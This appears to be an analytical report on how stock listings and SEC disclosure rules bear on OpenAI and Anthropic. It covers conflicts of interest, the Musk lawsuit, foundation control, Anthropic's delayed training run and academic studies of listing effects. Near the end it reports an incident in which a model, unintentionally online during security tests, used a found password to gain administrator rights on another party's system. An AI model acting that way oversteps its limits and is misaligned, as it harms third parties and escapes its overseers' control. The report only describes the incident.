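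Altman denies that his investments influenced OpenAI's decisions. He testified that he stayed out of discussions where he might have a conflict, Outlook Business reports. Recusal is a normal safeguard, and no court has found that he did anything wrong. But he also testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power, according to GeekWire. Helion and Cerebras sell those things, so staying out of specific discussions may still leave him with a good deal of influence.

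Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's dealings as part of OpenAI's listing. The form would require OpenAI to disclose the value of each deal and of the executive's interest in it, and to explain who approves such deals. This can include deals with companies in which the executive no longer has an interest. Altman had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025, according to The Law Reporters' *Altman Holds Stakes Worth Over $2B in Companies Linked to OpenAI*, but a 2027 prospectus could still have to describe OpenAI's earlier dealings with Reddit.

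### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, asked a federal court to undo its conversion into a for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman, and award at least $150 billion in damages. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury found that Musk had known since 2021 about the conduct he complained of but did not sue until 2024, according to Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late*.

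The ruling removed the most direct threat to OpenAI's structure but did not establish that the structure was lawful. The jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer said he would appeal, although the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. OpenAI would have to tell investors about a pending appeal, because a win for Musk could revive the demand to unwind the company.

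The attorneys general could also reopen the matter. California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and it reserved all its rights.

### The dispute over whether the foundation is really in control

Robert Weissman of the watchdog group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow the nonprofit's values. Kolter's later testimony about two formal delays is some evidence against his view. Events before the restructuring support both sides, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.

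Taylor, the foundation's chair, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the supervision OpenAI promised the states. It also thinks the foundation gives too slowly. The foundation made about $41 million of grants in 2025. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, and $1 billion is less than 1% of its wealth. Nearly all of that wealth is in unlisted shares, which are hard to sell, but an IPO would make this a much weaker excuse for giving slowly.

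Other critics say the nonprofit gave up too much when the restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely OpenAI is to become worth many trillions of dollars, since the caps would have mattered little at lower values. The foundation's right to extra shares would compensate it for part of this potential loss, but only if the share price passes the tenfold threshold.

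OpenAI rejects the general charge. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), it told California's attorney general that a petition by nonprofits and labour leaders "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. After the restructuring, it wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that it had "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Its formal structure gives that claim some support, because its foundation appoints the whole board and can stop a release directly, while Anthropic's Trust elects only a majority and has to act through directors. But OpenAI did not answer when CalMatters asked, for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), how it would keep the foundation independent. The overlap between the two boards is the strongest argument against OpenAI's claim.

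### What an IPO could change

OpenAI would need the foundation's approval to sell shares that carry a vote for directors to the public, unless the shares fell within the exceptions for Class B stock. It could avoid this requirement by selling shares without that vote, but public investors would then have no say in choosing the board. If approval were required, nine of the eleven people deciding for the foundation would also be directors of the company seeking to list.

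OpenAI has not published two contracts that would show how strong the foundation's position is. One gives the safety committee its right of approval, and the other requires the company to provide the foundation with staff and services. A company filing an S-1 generally has to include material contracts with its major shareholders, even if they are part of ordinary business. OpenAI should therefore have to file both contracts and the Microsoft agreement, though it could redact some terms. The 2024 board resolution that defines the safety committee's authority belongs to the foundation, so it could stay private even after the company lists.

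## Reporting after listing and whether public investors change a lab's conduct

A listed company has to keep reporting for as long as the public holds its shares. Anthropic's first regular report will be its annual report for 2026, because its prospectus already contained accounts to the end of September. Under the usual deadlines, Anthropic must file it by 31 March 2027. The report will give investors the first audited figures for the year that produced most of the company's revenue to date.

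### What a listed company owes

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report (Form 10-K), with audited accounts | The end of the financial year | 90 days for a newly listed company, later 60 for a large one |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q), unaudited | The end of each of the first three quarters | 45 days, later 40 |
| Current report (Form 8-K) | Certain listed events | Usually four business days |
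| Equal access (Regulation FD) | Giving material information to selected investors or analysts | At the same time if intentional, otherwise within about a day |
| Nasdaq's own disclosure rule | News likely to affect the share price | Promptly, unless the company has a good reason for secrecy |

Most events that trigger a current report are financial or legal, such as an acquisition, a change of auditor or the departure of a director. A company must also report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. If someone stole the weights of a Claude model (the numbers it learned in training), Anthropic would probably have to announce the theft, although the US attorney general can delay such a report to protect national security. The rules don't specifically require a report for an alarming test result or a change in a training schedule.

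The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and its accounts fairly present the company's finances, and that they have checked the procedures for getting important information to them. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was wilful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore has a personal reason to make sure he hears bad news. From its second annual report, Anthropic must also assess its financial controls, and its auditor must give an opinion on them.

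A listed company that gives some investors a material figure has to publish it for everyone. This will be a large change for companies used to briefing private investors. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's backers were working from two revenue figures that differed by about $20 billion, and the public learned of both from newspapers.

### Lawsuits over later statements

Investors who sue over statements made after a listing usually rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. The rule covers what executives tell the market in essays and interviews as well as in formal reports. These suits are harder to win than suits over a prospectus, because investors must show that the speaker lied or was reckless, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. They do not have to show that they read the statement, since courts generally presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects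 it.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission supports a claim over misleading statements under Rule 10b-5 only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A lab that publishes nothing about its safety tests is therefore less exposed to such claims than one that calls its model safe and leaves out the failures. This could discourage labs from discussing safety at all.

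But a lab that does make claims about safety could face SEC charges if it misdescribes its safeguards to investors. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft after two fatal crashes.

### The SEC's plans to require less

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. The plan was still a proposal on 24 November, when a group of Wharton professors argued that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms (Schrand, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*).

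*200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), by the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed. Organised campaigns can produce many near-identical letters, so the objections of professional bodies are better evidence. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the CFA Institute and two groups representing financial advisers warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for clients. A survey described in *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll* (Cohn, 2026) also found that most investors preferred quarterly reports.

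Half-yearly reports can miss large changes in an AI lab's finances. If Anthropic had already been public in 2026 and had reported half-yearly, its first-half accounts would have shown an operating loss of $693 million, but not that a $1.67 billion loss in the first quarter had turned into a $974 million profit in the second. The drop in quarterly revenue growth from 144% to 47% could have gone unreported until early 2027.

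The SEC argues that frequent reports cost money and encourage managers to think only about the next quarter. Studies disagree on the second point. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) studied US companies between 1950 and 1970, as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports, and found that investment fell substantially. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found no such effect in the United Kingdom, which required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014. Fewer than 10% of the British companies had stopped publishing them by the end of 2015. If US companies behaved the same way, most would keep reporting quarterly, but those with bad news would have the most reason to stop.

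Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, adds that more reporting options could leave the market less standardised. If one lab reported quarterly and another half-yearly, an investor could see a price war in the first lab's accounts months before it appeared in the second's.

Other proposals would also affect AI labs:

- **Shareholder proposals.** In September the SEC proposed scrapping its rules on these, as Beyoud reports in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* (2026). Under the current rule, someone who has held $25,000 of shares for a year can put a question to a shareholder vote, so people who first bought in Anthropic's IPO could not do so until November 2027. The founders could outvote them, but the count would show how many other shareholders disagreed.
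- **Executive pay.** In November the SEC proposed reducing the number of executives whose pay a company must detail, and the perks it must report, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*.
- **Raising more money.** A proposal from May would let newly listed companies sell more shares using a shorter registration form, which would help a lab that needed cash quickly for compute.

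The SEC could adopt these plans with little internal debate. In *A one-person quorum*, a critical opinion piece, Behar (2026) reports that a rule change now lets a single commissioner act for the whole agency.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on his personal website (Amodei, 2026). In the essay, he proposed new AI laws and announced steps that Anthropic would take on its own. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

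Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The second group is about 2% of its 5,300 employees, but probably a much larger share of those teams.

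Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This could affect sales sooner than the training delay, because Anthropic can sell access to a finished model immediately, while one that begins training in January needs weeks or months of work first. Customers can still use the current models.

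#### Whether the delay was material

The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and size. The delay was certain, but its effect on revenue was still uncertain.

If Anthropic's next model would raise sales by 10%, delaying its release by six weeks would cost the company roughly $0.9 billion, since it sells about $9.3 billion of services in six weeks at October's annual run-rate of $81 billion. The loss would be about 1% of a year's revenue. Accountants often treat 5% as a rough threshold for materiality, although the SEC's staff warn against relying on a percentage alone.

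A competitor's response could make the cost much larger. If the delay let a rival's model permanently take 5% of Anthropic's revenue, and investors valued the remaining revenue as they had before, the company would lose about $65 billion of its $1.3 trillion market value. Anthropic warns investors that its success depends on having the best models, so it would find it hard to argue that the combination of postponing its next model and pausing releases is unimportant. The two decisions together were probably material, though a six-week training delay alone might not have been.

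#### What investors already knew

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it postponed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month to guard against theft of model weights. It did not date the delay, name the model or disclose whether the model's release date had changed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth.

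These may be the same delay, since six weeks is more than a month and both accounts mention protecting the weights. But Amodei also gives alignment as a reason, and the October filing described a postponement in the past tense, while the run he describes was not due to start until a later month.

If Amodei was describing a second delay, it matters when managers decided on it, but Nolan's report does not give the date. Anthropic's prospectus had to be accurate and complete on 18 November, when the registration took effect, and by then managers may well have known that a run due that month would not begin. The date also matters because employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). Insider trading law would have barred anyone who knew of a material, unpublished delay from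 selling, but none of these reports alleges that anyone with such knowledge sold shares.

#### Whether an essay was a proper way to announce it

No item on Form 8-K covers a training delay. Regulation FD still applies if the news is material, and a post on a chief executive's website may not satisfy the regulation.

The best-known case on this point involved Reed Hastings, an Anthropic director. In 2012, when he was chief executive of Netflix, he wrote on Facebook that customers had watched more than a billion hours in a month. The SEC investigated but took no action against him. It said in 2013 that companies may use social media for such news if they have told investors which channels to watch. If Anthropic had named Amodei's website as one of its channels, or filed an 8-K at the same time, it would have little to worry about. Fast press coverage also limited any advantage for people who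 already followed Amodei's essays.

The essay now carries more legal risk than before the listing. If Anthropic had secretly started training in December, investors who lost money when the truth came out could sue for fraud. If January passes without a new start date, the company will have to consider whether its silence has made the earlier statement misleading. Courts disagree about the extent of a company's duty to update a statement that was true when made.

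#### How the shares and commentators reacted

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which would be a gain of about $90 billion at the company's first-day value. The rise doesn't show that investors were rewarding the company for caution.

Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may have bought because of those rumours, or because they took the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful. The shares had also fallen 13% between the open and close of their first day, so a 7% move was not exceptional. A proper test would remove the movement of the wider market and compare the rest with the shares' normal swings, but six days of trading were too few to establish what was normal.

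The delay also fits what Anthropic was saying before it listed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Anthropic had already made temporary changes to its pace by then, according to Fortune (2026). The November delay is therefore poor evidence that listing made the company more cautious, though it is some evidence that listing did not immediately make it less cautious.

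Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. The six-week delay counts against a strict version of that view, but it is short, and Amodei still rejects a complete pause. He proposes that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes does not.

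Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Financial reports cannot show whether a company has delayed training, because it can use the same chips for research, for customers or for a new model. Evaluators working inside the company could check. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and wants the law to require them.

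### OpenAI's revenue memo

OpenAI is changing its priorities before it lists. On 3 December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would be the company's main measure, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). He said staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and plan around six months instead of two years. He called weekly users a "proxy metric" because they bring in money only after a second step.

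Discounting means counting a dollar expected later as worth less than a dollar today. Suppose one project would bring in $100 million in six months and another $150 million in two years. At a discount rate of 25% a year, the slower project is worth more today, at about $96 million against $89 million. At 50%, the faster one is worth more, at about $82 million against $67 million. The two are worth the same at about 31%. The effect of the new measure therefore depends heavily on the rate, which Constantin's report does not give.

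The measure also counts revenue, not profit. A project that brought in $100 million and cost $150 million would score higher than one that brought in $80 million over the same period and cost $20 million. OpenAI's operating loss is already larger than its revenue, and a target that ignores costs could increase that loss. Investors who look at its audited accounts will care about both revenue and profit.

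Brockman linked the change to the listing, writing that "we'll have increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". That is unusually direct evidence that managers expect public investors to affect how they run a lab. But OpenAI urgently needed revenue while it was still private, and might well have sent the same memo without planning to list. Its run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below target and roughly the same as two months earlier. It was also using up cash far faster than planned and struggling to complete a funding round.

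A shorter planning period may also make sense in a fast-moving field. Brockman argued that "two years is an eternity in AI", and OpenAI says it will keep making long-term bets such as drug development. Work that never produces revenue of its own is the greater concern. A researcher who wants six months to study a rare failure may struggle to justify it under the new measure. OpenAI's directors must ignore revenue when they make decisions about safety, but staff choose most projects before any director sees them.

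### Does disclosure discipline managers?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that managers behave better when investors can see what they do. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) tested this using a 1964 law that extended disclosure rules to large US companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. From when the law was proposed to when it took effect, shares in the most affected companies outperformed those of similar companies on the New York Stock Exchange by 11.5% to 22.1%. Investors evidently valued the rules, although some of the gain may have come at the expense of insiders.

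The researchers concluded that disclosure probably makes managers focus more narrowly on shareholder value. That is good for investors in an ordinary company, but more ambiguous for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose directors also have a duty to pursue a public mission.

A study of mines is more encouraging about safety. Since 2010, US law has required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published the records online. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines not covered by the law. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. Publishing the same facts where investors would see them appears to have changed how managers ran the mines.

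An AI lab has no equally good count of the dangers it has avoided. If it had to list safety incidents in its annual report, managers could try to prevent them, but they could also shorten the list by defining incidents more narrowly and looking less hard for them. A disclosure rule would work best for events that outsiders can confirm, such as a model breaking into another company's systems.

### Does listing shorten managers' horizons?

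Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives, and some 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. The survey shows that managers are tempted to put short-term earnings first, but not whether listing causes companies to invest less overall.

#### Investment

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries between 2001 and 2011. The private companies invested nearly 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones less than 4%. Private companies also responded more strongly to new opportunities, and the difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news.

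Differences other than listing could still explain the comparison, so the researchers looked at companies that had gone public to let owners sell shares, without raising new money. These companies became less responsive to investment opportunities after they listed. The researchers also studied changes in state taxes, which alter the return on an investment for reasons unrelated to the company. Private companies adjusted their investment in response, while listed ones barely did.

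The main investment measure was spending on physical assets, and research spending could not be separated out in the data on private companies. Later studies with other data reached different conclusions. Feldman, Kawano, Patel and colleagues (2021) used US tax returns and found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research. Companies also devoted a larger share of their investment to research after an IPO, and a smaller share after leaving the stock market.

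Gilje and Taillard (2016) examined 74,670 US natural gas projects. Private producers responded less than listed ones to new opportunities, particularly when drilling needed a lot of capital, and often sold those projects to listed companies. This suggests that when projects are expensive, easier access to money can outweigh any short-term pressure.

#### Innovation

Bernstein (2015) studied whether going public changes the quality of a company's inventions. Companies may list just after their best discoveries, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. He compared roughly 1,500 US companies that completed an IPO between 1985 and 2003 with about 320 that filed for one but withdrew.

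The two groups might also differ because weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw. Bernstein addressed this by using Nasdaq movements in the two months after each filing. More companies cancel their plans when the market falls in that period, but a brief fall has little to do with the quality of a particular company's research. The fall therefore works somewhat like a lottery that makes some companies more likely to stay private.

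Going public reduced the average quality of a company's patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. It did not change the number of patents. Inventors became about 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. But listed companies also hired new inventors and acquired more technology from outside, so they did not necessarily become less innovative overall.

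The method applies only to companies whose decision about listing depended on a short-term market movement. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the results come from smaller companies in an earlier period. Acharya and Xu (2017) found that listed companies had a better record of innovation than private ones in industries that depend on outside finance, but not in industries that can pay for research from their own profits. Wies and Moorman (2015) studied 207 makers of packaged consumer goods and found that they launched more products after listing but fewer breakthroughs.

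#### What this means for labs with founder control

AI labs depend extremely heavily on outside money, so the most relevant studies are those of expensive projects, which suggest that a listing will let labs invest more. The public may not benefit, because a lab can spend the money on making models more capable faster than it learns to control them.

Asker and his colleagues' results apply less well to Anthropic. The private companies they studied were mostly small and had few owners, while Anthropic already had many outside investors watching its growth before it listed. Their main measure would also capture little of Anthropic's largest investments, because Anthropic has rented most of its compute.

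Bernstein found that the quality of inventions declined less when the chief executive also chaired the board and so had a more secure job. This suggests that Anthropic's founders, whom public shareholders cannot outvote, should have similar freedom to pursue slow research. OpenAI's foundation could protect the company's executives in the same way, but it could also dismiss them.

Founder control does much less to stop researchers from leaving. Many employees of a newly listed lab can sell shares worth far more than their salaries, and some may start companies or stop working. Those most worried about safety may also find it easier to resign. Anthropic's staff numbers will not show these departures, because the company can replace a senior researcher with a new recruit and report the same total.

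None of these studies measures whether a listed company becomes less careful with a dangerous technology. Instead of cutting research, a lab under pressure from investors might shorten its safety tests or release a model a month earlier, which would make its accounts look better. The founders can refuse, but they own large stakes and may need investors to buy more shares.

### Who else can use the disclosures

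A business that builds its products on Claude can use Anthropic's accounts to judge whether prices are likely to last. If Anthropic's cost of serving customers rises faster than its revenue, the business may want a fixed-price contract or a second supplier. Large customers could once ask for such figures privately, but now a small software company can read the same quarterly report as a bank.

Regulators can compare what a lab tells different audiences. If a lab calls a risk minor in a safety report to California and serious in its annual report, officials have a reason to ask why. Competition authorities can track how much labs buy from cloud companies that also invest in them. These authorities can already demand confidential documents, but public reports help them decide which to request. Foreign governments can read the same reports, even though they may have no power over a US lab.

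Safety researchers can learn from incidents as well as from spending figures. Radar Digital reports that a faulty setup left Anthropic's models connected to the internet during security tests run with an outside partner. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator rights on someone else's system. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments. Other labs can check their tests for the same fault, although they would need far more technical detail to reproduce the behaviour.

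Once a company is listed, federal law also forbids it to punish employees for reporting suspected securities fraud. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in a large case. An Anthropic researcher who believed the company had lied to investors about a safety test could use these rules. They would not cover a researcher who thought a model was dangerous if the company had described the danger accurately.
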